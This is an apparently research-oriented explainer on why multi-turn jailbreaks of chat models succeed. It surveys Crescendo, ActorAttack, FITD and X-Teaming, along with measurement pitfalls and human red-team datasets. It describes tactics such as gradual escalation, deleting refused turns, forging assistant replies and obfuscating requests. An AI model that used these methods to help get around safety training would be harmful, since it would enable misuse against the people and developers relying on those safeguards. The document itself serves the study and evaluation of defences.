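# Conversation history or accumulated content: why multi-turn jailbreaks succeed

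## What is a multi-turn jailbreak, and what could explain its success?

Companies train chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to refuse certain requests, such as those for weapons instructions or hate speech. A jailbreak is an attempt to get a model, called the target model, to produce the forbidden output anyway. Many jailbreaks consist of a single message with unusual wording. In a multi-turn jailbreak, the attacker spreads the attempt over two or more messages. The attacker usually opens with harmless questions and reaches the sensitive request late, sometimes without ever stating it in full.

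In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), a survey of the field, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) counted 45 distinct multi-turn jailbreak methods by August 2026. Some beat single-message jailbreaks by a wide margin. In *LLMs know their vulnerabilities*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2024) compared eleven attacks on models of the time. Their own multi-turn attack succeeded on 77.7% of harmful requests on average, against 50.8% for the best single-message attack. The other two multi-turn attacks succeeded on 49.3% and 19.3%, so using several messages is not an advantage in itself.

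A multi-turn jailbreak may succeed because of the order of the dialogue, the replies the model has already given, or the attacker's reactions to those replies. Or the dialogue itself may matter little, and the attack may work because of the information that ends up in the model's context or because the attacker had many tries.

### What the model receives

A language model continues a sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments into which software splits text. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that a chat is "still just a sequence of tokens", because software converts the list of messages into one long sequence and inserts special markers that show where each user message or model reply begins and ends. Different models use different markers.

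The model also keeps no memory between messages. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Using the Messages API*, Claude's API is stateless by default, so developers send the full conversation history with each request. OpenAI likewise describes each text-generation request as "independent and stateless". A chat app resends the history for the user.

In the notation of Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, lightly adapted, one step of a conversation looks like this:

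r_t ~ M(q_t | H_(t−1))

Here t is the turn number, q_t is the user's message at that turn, r_t is the reply and M is the target model. H_(t−1) is the conversation history before turn t, made up of the message and reply pairs from (q_1, r_1) to (q_(t−1), r_(t−1)), in order. The bar means "given", and ~ means that the reply is sampled at random according to the probabilities the model assigns to possible continuations, so the same history can lead to a refusal on one occasion and compliance on another.

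Conversation history can influence a model's reply only as text in the model's context. Suppose a user asks about the food of Liguria, then asks for three dinner menus, then requests a shopping list for the second one. The model can identify the right menu because all three are in the text it is continuing. If agreeing to help earlier makes the model more likely to agree later, that effect must also come from the text of the earlier agreement.

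Anthropic tells developers that they can write earlier assistant messages themselves. Developers can use this to show the model an example of a good answer, but an attacker who controls the message sequence can use it to give the target model a fabricated history containing replies it never gave.

When a model reasons before it answers, its reasoning can be part of the context without being part of the visible conversation. The OpenAI and Anthropic interfaces return this reasoning in encrypted form for the developer to send back. According to Anthropic, whether Claude's earlier reasoning stays in context depends on the model. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that on some Claude models, a block of reasoning is tied to everything that came before it. For certain accounts, Anthropic returns an error if someone has altered the messages before such a block. The request goes through if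 the developer drops the block, so the check makes it harder to edit a history while keeping its reasoning, but it does not prevent edited histories.

### Four attacks that recur in the literature

*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) introduced Crescendo, a multi-turn jailbreak that begins with a general question about a topic and escalates in small steps, each of which refers back to what the model has just written. The researchers first ran it by hand, then automated it with a second language model as the attacker.

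ActorAttack, the method of Ren and colleagues, approaches the forbidden subject through people, books and other things connected with it. The attacking model writes the messages in advance by simulating the target's answers, and adjusting them during the real conversation is optional. (The method's later name is ActorBreaker.)

*Foot-In-The-Door* (Weng, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes FITD, an attack that prepares a series of increasingly severe requests. After a refusal, it either adds an intermediate request or presses the model to bring its previous answer into line with the request.

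*X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among several language-model agents. One plans, one writes the messages, one scores each reply, and one rewrites messages when the score drops.

When the target model refuses, the automated tools in Crescendo and FITD delete the refused message from the history and try something else. Crescendo's attacking model keeps a log of the failure, but the target does not receive that log. In the history that precedes a successful answer, the target therefore appears to have cooperated throughout.

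### How researchers count success

Researchers usually measure a jailbreak's success by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which a judge rules that the target model complied. The judge is generally another language model but may be a person. Rahman and colleagues, for example, have GPT-4o score every reply from 1 to 5 and count the attack as successful if any reply gets a 5. Their judge agreed with a separately trained classifier in 84.5% of cases and with LlamaGuard 3, another safety filter, in 69.1%.

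The choice of judge can affect measured success rates more than the choice of attack. FITD and X-Teaming scored nearly the same against GPT-4o under their own judges, at 86.8% and 87.9%. When Zhang and colleagues rescored the outputs of several attacks, counting a success only where three different judges agreed, FITD fell to 17.6% and X-Teaming to 72.6%. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) also found that its model judges' verdicts did not always match its definition of a successful jailbreak, and it repeated five attacks by hand to check.

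An ASR also depends on the budget, meaning the turns, retries, restarts and queries that the attacker may use. The budgets in the original papers are far apart:

- Crescendo's automated version had ten rounds per conversation, up to ten rephrasings after refusals, and ten independent runs for each task.
- ActorAttack had three conversations of at most five messages.
- FITD had twelve levels of severity and three attempts, and used 16 queries per request on average.
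- X-Teaming normally had ten plans, seven turns and up to four rewrites of a message. Its much-quoted 96.2% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet came from a larger allowance of fifty plans, ten turns and five rewrites.

The same attack with the same budget can have very different success rates, depending on whether runs or tasks are counted. Russinovich and colleagues reported that 56.2% of Crescendo's runs against GPT-4 succeeded, which is the rate to expect from a single conversation. A persistent attacker would succeed on more tasks, since at least one of ten runs succeeded on 49 of the 50 tasks (98%).

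### The candidate explanations

Ren and colleagues explain their results mainly by *content*, the information and requests in the conversation. They argue that safety training covers openly harmful requests but not innocent-looking questions close to them in meaning, and ActorAttack consists of such questions. This explanation doesn't depend on dialogue, so if it is right, the same material should work about as well in a single message.

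Russinovich and colleagues put more weight on the model's own earlier replies. They think Crescendo exploits the model's tendency to follow patterns and attend to recent text, especially text it generated itself. Weng and colleagues start from the foot-in-the-door effect in social psychology, in which people who have agreed to a small request are more likely to agree to a bigger one. In the classic experiment, people who had displayed a small road-safety sign were much more willing to accept a large, ugly one. The analogy implies that both the order of the messages (small before large) and the model's record of compliance matter. But it is only an analogy, because the model has a transcript of the conversation rather than a person's memory of having agreed and possible wish to be consistent.

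A less psychological possibility is that a long history may weaken refusals whatever it contains. Li and colleagues' accumulation hypothesis attributes success to the volume of context, regardless of how the attacker has arranged it. Their competing organisation hypothesis attributes success to how the attacker structures the harmful intent across the turns, even at a constant volume. Their own experiments somewhat favour the organisation hypothesis. Organisation here includes the order of the messages, what they are about and whether they progress towards a goal.

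The remaining two candidates concern the attacker. An attacker who reads each reply before writing the next message can work around obstacles, and X-Teaming presents this *adaptation* as its main advantage. ActorAttack fits this explanation poorly, because Ren and colleagues report high success from the prewritten messages alone. They suspect that models trained on similar data give similar answers, so an attacker can prepare well enough by simulating the conversation.

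*Extra tries* are perhaps the easiest explanation to underrate. Even a modest chance of success per conversation adds up over ten conversations. The attempts also need to vary. Ren and Rahman and their colleagues set the randomness of the target's replies to zero, so resending the same text gains the attacker little, and a new try has to be a different conversation.

### What each explanation predicts

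Researchers can distinguish between these explanations by altering a finished dialogue and checking whether the jailbreak still works. They can *fold* the dialogue by combining the user's messages into one, which produces the single-message version. They can *cut* it by sending only the last messages in a new conversation. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (2026) does this to measure how much of the earlier history an attack still needs. Researchers can also *reorder* the messages or *forge* the model's replies by replacing them with other text.

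Folding the Ligurian dinner conversation into one message does little harm, because that message can ask for some background, three menus and a shopping list for the second menu. Cutting the earlier turns ruins the request, because "the second one" no longer refers to anything. Reordering the turns puts the shopping list before the menus. Forging the model's replies gives it three menus it never wrote, but it can still make the shopping list from them.

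For a jailbreak, the predictions are roughly these:

| If success comes from | Folded | Cut | Reordered | Forged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the content supplied | holds if the message carries the same information | holds until needed information is gone | little change, if references still make sense | holds if the forged text carries the same information |
| the amount of context | holds at equal length | falls, and filler of equal length restores it | no change | no change at equal length |
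| the order of messages | holds if the message keeps the order | falls when the early steps go | falls | no change |
| the model's own replies | falls, since the replies are gone | falls once the cut removes the replies | little change | falls if wording matters, holds if the label "assistant" is enough |
| the attacker's adaptation | falls, unless the message keeps the replies that the attacker answered | falls if the last messages answer missing replies | falls, since messages and replies no longer match | holds if the forged replies fit the messages |
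| extra tries | holds at an equal number of tries | the same | the same | the same |

If a forged reply matches word for word what the model would have written, the two histories are the same sequence of tokens, and (hidden reasoning aside) the model cannot treat them differently. Who wrote the reply therefore cannot matter in itself, though it can matter if the forger fails to reproduce the wording or degree of caution of the model's genuine replies.

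The bottom row also contains a pitfall. Attackers keep the conversations that worked, and when replies are sampled randomly, some of those conversations would fail if repeated exactly. A drop in success after folding or cutting is therefore hard to interpret unless somebody has also rerun the original unchanged.

Russinovich and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on LLaMA-2 70b, an open model from Meta. They took a three-message Crescendo dialogue that had led the model to write a paragraph containing a swear word, and tested it with some messages left out. They measured compliance by the probability that the reply would open with "Sure" rather than "I", as in "I cannot". For the second message, this probability was 36.2% alone and 99.99% after the first. For the third, it was 99.9% after both of the others, but 17.3% when the first was left out.

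The history clearly mattered here, but we can't tell from this result what about it mattered, because leaving out a message shortens the context, takes away information, removes a reply and breaks the escalation all at once. In a more informative variation, the researchers kept both earlier messages and changed the last one, which had referred to the swear word only as "it", by replacing "it" with "the f-word". The score dropped below 1%. The earlier conversation was the same, so its length, its order and the model's replies were not enough to explain the jailbreak's success; the wording of the final request also mattered. This was one dialogue about a mild offence, on a model that is now old, and the first word of a reply is a crude measure.

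The explanations can all be partly true. In a Crescendo attack, the target's replies supply material, the attacker reads them before choosing the next message, the requests grow more sensitive, and the tool discards any message the target refuses. Each explanation may also matter more in some attacks than in others. Live adaptation plays a smaller part in ActorAttack, where the messages are written before the conversation starts, than in X-Teaming, where the attacker uses a score for every reply to choose the next message.

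## Which comparisons can separate history from content?

Russinovich and colleagues left out a message, which changes several things about a conversation at once. Most other edits have the same problem. The table lists the edits researchers use, what each keeps the same, and what it changes besides the factor being tested.

| Edit | What stays the same | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Send only the final message | The wording of the last request | Earlier information, replies, build-up and length all go; phrases like "the second one" lose their meaning |
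| Combine the user messages into one | The user's words and their order | The replies go; the model sees every request before answering any, and answers once |
| Send the last *k* user messages in a new conversation | The wording and order of those messages | Earlier information and length go; the new replies may not fit the messages that follow |
| Reorder the messages | The user's words | References break; a different request may come last; the old replies no longer fit |
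| Neutralise the replies (put an empty "Acknowledged" in place of each) | The user messages and the number of turns | The history gets shorter; user messages may refer to text that has gone |
| Neutralise with filler as long as the original replies | The user messages, the number of turns and the rough length | Long, repetitive replies are odd in themselves |
| Forge the replies | The user messages and the number of turns | The information, tone and length of the replies may all change together |
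| Retry without any edit | Every user message | Only chance, at first; if the model writes new replies, later messages may not fit them |

No single edit isolates the history, but comparisons between some pairs of versions come close. A combined prompt puts the user text in one block, while a neutralised dialogue splits the same text into several messages with "Acknowledged" between them. If a jailbreak works in the neutralised dialogue but not in the combined prompt, the division into turns probably matters. If it works in the original dialogue but not in the neutralised one, the replies matter because of their content or their length, and the filler version helps to tell which.

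Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, used both kinds of neutralisation on ordinary tasks. They made the filler by repeating the placeholder until it had as many words as the reply it replaced. This matches length only approximately, and in a check on one model the token counts still differed substantially.

### A precedent from ordinary tasks

The cleanest comparison of this kind comes from outside jailbreak research. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) used 600 instructions from existing benchmarks for writing Python functions, database queries and software commands, solving school maths problems, describing tables and summarising documents.

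Each instruction is split into pieces called shards. In one maths problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is when he will have 60. The first shard is the question of how long he needs to get ready for a snowball fight. Each other shard adds one detail, such as the melting.

The researchers then presented every task in three ways:

- *Full*: the original instruction in one message.
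- *Concat*: all the shards in one message, as a bulleted list.
- *Sharded*: at most one shard per message, with the model replying after each.

Full and Concat differ only in wording, so comparing them shows whether splitting the prompt lost any information. Concat and Sharded contain the same information, but Sharded spreads it over a conversation, and comparing the two shows the effect of doing that.

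Across 15 models, with ten runs of each task in each condition, Concat scores averaged 95.1% of Full scores, while Sharded scores averaged 39% below Full. On the maths problems, GPT-4o scored 93.8 with the full instruction, 91.9 with the list (Concat) and 67.9 with the conversation (Sharded). The small loss in Concat came mostly from smaller models, which were more sensitive to the rewording.

For ordinary tasks, the same content can produce very different results depending on whether it comes in one message or several. Spreading a task over a conversation made the models worse at it, whereas spreading a harmful request is supposed to make them more likely to carry it out. Jailbreak researchers can therefore use the same experimental design, but they can't assume the result applies to jailbreaks. The two effects might even work against each other if a model that has become less likely to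 refuse also loses track of what the attacker wants.

In a further experiment on four of the six tasks, Laban and colleagues ended the sharded conversation with a message that restated every shard. GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1 to 76.6, but the model scored 90.9 when given the same list without the earlier conversation. The last message contained everything, so missing information can't explain the remaining gap of 14 points. Something in the earlier conversation was still lowering the score. The researchers' analysis suggests that the cause is the model's own replies, because models tend to answer too early, fill gaps with guesses and then rely on their own wrong answers.

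Two details of the design matter for anyone copying it. In the sharded condition, a second language model played the user, choosing which shard to reveal next and rewording it to fit the conversation, so the order and wording differed slightly from the list's. The researchers also scored every answer the model attempted and stopped at the first correct one, which gave the conversation several chances to succeed and the list only one. The conversation still did worse, which strengthens the finding. In jailbreak research, however, an attack counts as successful if any of its replies does, so the conversation's extra chances work in its favour.

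*Same Evidence, Different Answers* (2026) removes both complications. Its shards come in a fixed order, and only the answer after the last one counts.

The gap between full and sharded instructions persists in newer models. Li, Li and colleagues tested both conditions on five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, and all five did worse with sharded instructions. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores fell by between 0.137 (GPT-5.6 Luna) and 0.224 (Qwen3-14B). The study had no Concat condition, so these figures include any effect of the rewording.

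### Similar comparisons in safety research

*ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of sending an attack, using 50 harmful requests and four open models. The models received either the final message alone, the whole dialogue flattened into one user message, or the dialogue as separate turns. On average, the judge rated answers as nearly complete or better for 37.5% of requests with the final message alone, 73.5% with the flattened dialogue and 97.5% with separate turns. When only the highest rating counted, the figures were 9%, 29% and 90%.

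The first step, from 37.5% to 73.5%, is good evidence that content matters, because adding the earlier text raised the success rate even without a conversation. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues take the second step as proof that the conversational structure has its own effect. It may have one, but the comparison favours the dialogue. They found these dialogues with an automated search that allowed up to 100 attempts per request and tested every candidate in dialogue form, and they ran no similar search for the best single message. The dialogues also typically began with a system message, which normally contains the developer's standing instructions, and flattening moved that text into the user's message.

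Nor were these live conversations. An attacking model wrote both sides in advance, so the third condition tests a fabricated history.

The first condition isn't equivalent to Laban's full instruction either. In a separate test on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, none of the plain harmful requests succeeded. The final messages of the dialogues, sent alone, succeeded 48% of the time, so some of the attack must have been in their wording. The success rate was 72% for the flattened dialogue and 90% for the dialogue itself, so only a fifth of the total rise from 0% comes from the conversational format.

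*DailySafe* (Deng, Rong and colleagues, 2026) compares conversations to combined messages with no attacker involved. It tests whether models detect everyday hazards that depend on something earlier in the conversation. In one case, a user cuts raw chicken on a board and later wants to prepare a tomato dish on it, without having mentioned washing it. The benchmark has 195 such conversations, each with three or four user messages and usually some photographs.

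Combining all the messages and images into one request lowered the share of cases that the 16 models handled safely by only about 1.2 percentage points on average. But the share rose for seven models and fell for nine, with changes ranging from a gain of 6.5 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash to a loss of 10.8 for MiMo-V2.6-Flash. A conversation also gives a model more chances to fail, because it counts as safe only if none of its replies contains unsafe guidance, while the combined version has just one reply.

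### How a comparison can mislead

Researchers often take attacks that worked and test whether they still work after an edit. This can make an edit with no effect seem to weaken the attacks. Suppose a dialogue and its single-message version each have a 50% chance of succeeding on any request. Out of 100 dialogues, about 50 will succeed. If a researcher folds only those 50 into single messages, about 25 will succeed, which may suggest that folding halves the success rate. But about 25 would also succeed if the researcher resent the 50 original dialogues unchanged.

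The remedy is to measure the effect of the edit against an unedited replay rather than the original result. The replay has to regenerate as much of the conversation as the edited version does. Li, Li and colleagues did this when they neutralised one reply at a time. After each edit, the model wrote new replies to all the later user messages. In the control, it did the same with the original reply left in place.

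Fresh unedited replays were a necessary control because the sample contained only failures, conversations in which a model did clearly worse than it had with the full instruction. Scores chosen for being low tend to rise on a second try even if nothing is changed. Neutralising a single reply improved scores by an average of 0.148 over the recorded results in 237 conversations. In a different set of 40 conversations with one model, it improved them by 0.085 over fresh unedited replays. Because the sets differ, the gap between these figures is not an exact measure of luck, but the second figure is better evidence that the edit itself had an effect.

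Another distortion arises when researchers try several edited versions and count the best one. If a version has probability p of succeeding, and n versions succeed or fail independently, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

*Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* looks for the shortest run of final user messages that recovers an attack's original score. A five-message attack has four shorter versions, and a lucky result with any of them makes the attack appear to need less history than it does. If each version has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 59%. The main test also uses only successful attacks, some of which would fail on a second run even at full length, and this biases the result the other way. Multiple tries can also skew results for methods such as M2S, which rewrites a dialogue as a single prompt, if researchers compare the best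 of several rewrites with one run of the dialogue.

The number of attempts can greatly affect the success rate. In the search by Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues, success against gpt-oss-120b rose from 40% of requests after ten attempts to 90% after 100. A fair comparison gives both formats the same number of attempts, or chooses the best version in one set of runs and measures it in another.

Experiments need repeated runs even when the model's randomness is set to zero. Li, Li and colleagues used that setting throughout, but when they ran 60 edits with large effects three times each, only 43 had the same kind of effect (better, worse or none) every time. Laban and colleagues found that even with the randomness of both the model and the simulated user at zero, good and bad runs of the same sharded task still differed by about 30 points. With single messages, the same setting reduced the difference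 for GPT-4o to between 3 and 6 points. Conversations probably vary more because a small difference in an early reply can change everything after it. An experiment with one run per format is therefore least reliable for multi-turn conversations, which are usually what researchers want to explain.

### Replaying a conversation is not the same as attacking live

Most of the edits in the table rely on fixed-transcript replay, which means sending a model recorded user messages instead of writing new ones in response to its answers. Suppose the second menu in the Ligurian dinner conversation included pesto, and the user replied "leave out the pine nuts". If the model writes new menus during the replay and the second one is now a fish stew, that message makes no sense. Keeping the recorded menus avoids the mismatch, but if the replay goes to a different model, those menus are forged replies.

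A failed replay therefore doesn't show that a live attacker would have failed. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues took 40 dialogues that had worked completely against gpt-oss-120b and sent them unchanged to other models, including some from other companies. By the looser of their two standards, 70% succeeded against Gemini 3 Flash but only 17.5% against Claude Opus 4.7. An attacker who could read Claude's refusals and change course might have done better, but the experiment can't show by how much.

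If a replay of an attack's last two messages succeeds without the first three, the first three were unnecessary for the model's answer. But the attacker may have needed them to learn from the replies what to ask next, as *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* notes about its own results. This matters less for attacks with prewritten messages, such as ActorAttack, which Zhang and colleagues call "offline", than for "online" ones such as Crescendo and X-Teaming. Replaying an online attack keeps what the attacker learned from the original conversation but doesn't let the attacker learn from a new one.

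### Why equal averages can hide a difference

Imagine a bookshop whose chatbot has instructions never to reveal how a detective novel ends. A tester chooses 100 novels and tries to get each ending in two ways, once over a conversation and once with the same user messages combined into one. The results are as follows:

| | Combined message works | Combined message fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
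| Conversation works | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Conversation fails | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Both formats have an ASR of 40%, but they often succeed on different novels. The chatbot gave away 20 endings in both formats, 20 only in single messages, and 20 only in conversations. A developer who tested only single messages and fixed every failure would still miss the 20 endings that the chatbot gave away only in conversations.

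Let b be the number of requests that succeed only as a conversation, c the number that succeed only as a combined message, and N the total. The difference between the two success rates is (b − c)/N, while the share of requests with different outcomes is (b + c)/N. When b and c are equal, the success rates are the same, however many requests have different outcomes. If both averages are 40%, between 0 and 80 of the 100 novels could have different outcomes.

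A tester who selected on success, combining the messages only for the 40 successful conversations, would see just the top row of the table. Half of the attacks would seem to have stopped working, and the tester would miss the 20 that work only as a combined message.

But chance alone can produce a table like this. If every novel had a 40% chance of being given away on any try, in either format, we would expect 48 novels to have different outcomes even though the format had no effect. The tester should therefore run the unchanged conversations a second time and compare the results. If the two identical runs disagree on about 40 novels, chance could explain the whole table. If they disagree on only six, most of the 40 differences probably come from the format. Running each format ten times per novel would be better, because the tester could then identify which novels are vulnerable to one format.

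If the averages differ, the novels with different outcomes in the two formats provide the evidence for which works better. Suppose 30 succeed only as a conversation and 10 only as a combined message. If each of those 40 were equally likely to fall in either group, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 450 experiments.

Real data show the same pattern. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) measured how often eight models refused harmful tasks for AI agents, in a single exchange and over several turns. Qwen3-8B refused 34.7% of the time in a single exchange and 33.5% over several turns, yet its outcome changed between the two settings for about one task in eight. The researchers warn that this was not a controlled comparison of formats, because the prompts and tools also differed. *Emerging Vulnerabilities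 in Frontier Models* (Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues, 2024) kept the prompts nearly identical and found average attack success rates of 21.0% for single messages and 24.1% for conversations. Many attacks worked in only one format, but the researchers ran each prompt only once.

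## What do conversations written by human red-teamers show?

Conversations between chat models and red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, are among the best-known evidence for the danger of multi-turn jailbreaks. In August 2024, Scale AI released Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ), a dataset of 537 successful conversations with 2,912 user messages, or about five per conversation. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han et al., 2024) reported that people succeeded on more than 70% of harmful requests against defences that had seemed almost immune to automated attacks.

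### How Scale collected the conversations

Most of the red-teamers had tested at least three leading language models before their release. They worked through a chat interface and could send as many messages as they liked. They could choose among three levels of randomness for the replies. They couldn't edit the replies, so the conversations contain no fabricated history.

The 240 harmful requests came from HarmBench, a standard benchmark. One red-teamer had up to 30 minutes for each request. If they got only a partial answer, a second red-teamer started over without seeing the first attempt. A reviewer checked every apparent success, and if the reviewer rejected it, another red-teamer could try. Finally, GPT-4o also had to classify the answer as harmful.

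The targets were four versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, each with an additional defence. RR and CYGNET act on the model's internal activations to disrupt harmful answers, LAT trains the model against disturbances to those activations, and DERTA trains it to refuse even when it has already begun to answer. The researchers compared the red-teamers with six automated attacks, all of which used a single message:

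| Defence | Human red-teamers | Best automated attack | At least one of six automated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% | 0% |

The human success rate exceeded 70% for three of the four defences. The automated results for CYGNET come from its developers' own tests, which may have given the model different standing instructions. Li, Han and colleagues warn against comparing those results directly with the human result.

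A lenient judge is unlikely to explain the gap, because both human and automated jailbreaks counted as successes only if GPT-4o and a person approved them. GPT-4o rejected between 6% and 12% of the human jailbreaks that reviewers had approved, which lowered the human scores.

### Skill and dialogue changed together

The study compared people who could send several messages with software that could send one. It did not test the other two combinations:

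| | One message | Several messages |
|---|---|---|
| Automated attacker | Tested | Not tested |
| Human attacker | Not tested | Tested |

If A stands for the attack success rate, the measured gap is the sum of two differences:

A(human, several) − A(automated, one) = [A(human, several) − A(human, one)] + [A(human, one) − A(automated, one)]

The first bracket is how much people gain from having a conversation, and the second is how much better people do than software when both have only one message. The experiment measured only the sum of the two, so any split between them would fit the results.

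Across the four defences, people succeeded in 685 of 960 cases, or 71%, and about 8% of those successes took only one message. People therefore succeeded with a single message in about 6% of all cases, which is a rough minimum for the missing human single-message rate. That rate could have been far higher if they had been asked to use only one message, because red-teamers who can have a conversation have little reason to fit everything into the opening. Li, Han and colleagues write that the other successes "required more than one turn", but their data show only that the red-teamers used more than one.

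Time and retries also differed. The red-teamers had a time limit but could send any number of messages, while the automated attacks ran with their default settings. The software had some advantages. Two of the automated attacks could use information from inside the model, and in the last column of the results, the software had six different methods for each request. But a person can work out why an attempt failed and try something unrelated. The procedure also gave second attempts to requests that had already produced a partial answer, which were probably the most likely to succeed on another try.

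The red-teamers also learned as they worked. One reported finding a method that worked very well against LAT, but didn't know whether it would have worked against CYGNET because the idea came too late to try there. Differences in the defences' results may therefore partly reflect what the red-teamers knew when they attacked each one.

Li, Han and colleagues left out Crescendo, an automated attack that uses several messages, because its code was not yet available. Sheta and Masoudi (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, later ran it on 200 HarmBench requests against the similar Llama 3.1 8B. It succeeded on 149, using about three user messages on average. The other 51 runs crashed because the attacking model's prompt had grown too long, so every run that finished succeeded. This result can't fill the empty cell in the table because the target had none of the four additional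 defences, but it does show that an automated attack can do very well against a small model when it has several messages.

When Gibbs and colleagues kept the wording nearly constant, the two formats differed by only about three percentage points. Their models and attacks were different from Scale's, so we can't conclude that dialogue accounts for only three points of Scale's gap. But we also have no good reason to attribute the whole gap to dialogue.

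Li, Han and colleagues say their results are not a one-to-one comparison with automated attacks. As follow-ups, they suggest limiting red-teamers to one message or condensing their conversations into single messages. M2S later condensed conversations from MHJ in this way, which tests whether the finished attack needs several messages. Limiting red-teamers to one message would instead test whether they need a conversation to come up with a successful attack.

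### What the published conversations leave out

MHJ contains only successful jailbreaks, so it can't show which tactics work best or whether longer conversations succeed more often. If 100 successful conversations use a tactic, the red-teamers may have tried it 120 times or 1,000 times. Scale also removed many requests related to biological, chemical and computer security before publishing the data.

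The published version of MHJ omits the model's replies, which Scale removed for safety reasons, so anyone replaying a conversation has to let a model write new ones. The dataset is therefore useful for testing the effect of the user's text by itself, but not the effect of the replies that the red-teamers received.

The paper reports that the average time for a successful attack ranged from 12.6 minutes for DERTA to 17.3 minutes for LAT. It doesn't report how many times the red-teamers started again, although their survey comments show that they did. Some went back to an earlier point in a conversation and continued from there, which they called forking. One described using harmless questions to find out which words set off a defence, then starting over with that knowledge.

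A published conversation of five messages may come at the end of a much longer search. The red-teamer remembers the abandoned attempts, but the target model never receives them. They affect the result only through the wording of the new messages, so their influence looks like an effect of content or skill rather than of conversation history.

### Signs that earlier replies mattered

The red-teamers gave each success a label for its main tactic. Sheta and Masoudi counted the labels in the 537 published conversations:

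- *Obfuscation*, disguising the sensitive part of a request: 156
- *Direct request*, simply asking: 146
- *Hidden intention streamline*, asking a series of questions that look harmless separately: 109
- *Request framing*, presenting the request as fiction or as an emergency, for example: 68
- *Injection*, supplying particular text to steer the output: 32
- *Output format*, asking for a certain style or type of document: 23
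- *Echoing*, asking the model to repeat or develop a statement: 3

Hidden intention streamline is the only tactic that needs several messages by definition, and it accounts for a fifth of the conversations. Against DERTA, 111 of the 211 successes were direct requests. These counts probably understate the role of dialogue, since red-teamers could choose only one label even when they combined several tactics. For example, a conversation labelled as obfuscation may also build on earlier replies.

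The paper's examples, one for each tactic, use the conversation in different ways. The direct request is a single message. In three others (echoing, hidden intention and request framing), the user asks the model to revise or add to something it has just written, much as someone might ask for a cheaper version of a dinner menu.

In the remaining three, the user mainly works with text they pasted into the conversation. The model acknowledges the text or comments on it, and the user then asks for something based on it. The model's reply adds almost nothing that the final request needs, so the user could have put the same information in one message.

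The seven examples were chosen as illustrations, so we can't infer from them how common each pattern is. When a message refers to an earlier reply, we can conclude only that the model needs the text of that reply. The attack might work equally well if the user pasted that text into a single message.

The survey contains more direct claims about conversation history. One red-teamer who attacked CYGNET found the model more willing to discuss harmful material "once it has already done so on its own terms". This fits the idea that earlier compliance makes later compliance more likely. Another asked CYGNET to explain its thinking and used the answer in the next attack, which is a clear case of adaptation.

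Several red-teamers said that earlier replies could make their attacks harder. RR responds to harmful content with gibberish, and a single such reply could spoil the rest of the conversation, so they had to go back or start again. LAT was also hard to jailbreak once it had begun to refuse. However, one red-teamer found that DERTA often became helpful again after a refusal. If these impressions are right, earlier replies affect later ones, but whether they help the attacker depends on their content and on the defence. Crescendo and FITD avoid the problem by deleting refused messages from the history.

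These are impressions from an optional survey, and red-teamers can be wrong about what is affecting a model. One red-teamer suspected that LAT remembered messages removed by forking. To create distance from those messages, the red-teamer sometimes asked about harmless topics, such as sheep in New Zealand, but didn't know whether this helped.

Sheta and Masoudi offer some indirect evidence about how much of an MHJ attack is visible in a single message. They used a detector that pairs a user's text with an agreeing reply such as "Sure" and measures how training on the pair would change the model's parameters. The score is higher when this change more closely resembles the one produced by known unsafe requests. They compared MHJ with 2,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chats with AI models.

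An MHJ conversation scored higher than a WildChat one 81% of the time when each user message was scored separately and the highest score was kept, and 74% of the time when all the user messages were joined before scoring. For successful Crescendo conversations, the figures were 50%, which is no better than chance, and 32%. Many human attacks therefore seem to contain at least one message that looks suspicious on its own, while Crescendo's messages seem to look ordinary. Even for the human attacks that used hidden intention, the separate-message figure was 80%.

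So findings about MHJ may not carry over to Crescendo, even though both consist of multi-turn jailbreaks. But the detector's scores depend heavily on the model used to compute them. With Qwen2.5-7B in place of Llama 3.1 8B, the separate-message figure for MHJ was only 56%, and joining the messages raised it to 59%.

### Collections that keep the failures

Two older datasets include unsuccessful attempts, so they are better suited to studying how success changes over a conversation. But their target models are much weaker than today's.

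*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes 38,961 attacks by 324 crowdworkers in the United States. Researchers at Anthropic randomly assigned the workers to models that differed in size and type of safety training. The workers rated their own success from 0 to 4, and by these ratings they succeeded about 35% of the time.

Random assignment allows a fair comparison between models, but the researchers did not assign conversation length. They asked for four exchanges without enforcing this, and most conversations had between one and four. A worker might stop early after a success or carry on because nothing had worked, so long conversations could have a low success rate even if every additional message helped.

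The researchers' automatic measure has the opposite problem. They scored every reply for harmlessness and used the lowest score for the whole conversation, which makes longer conversations look worse even if the history doesn't affect the model.

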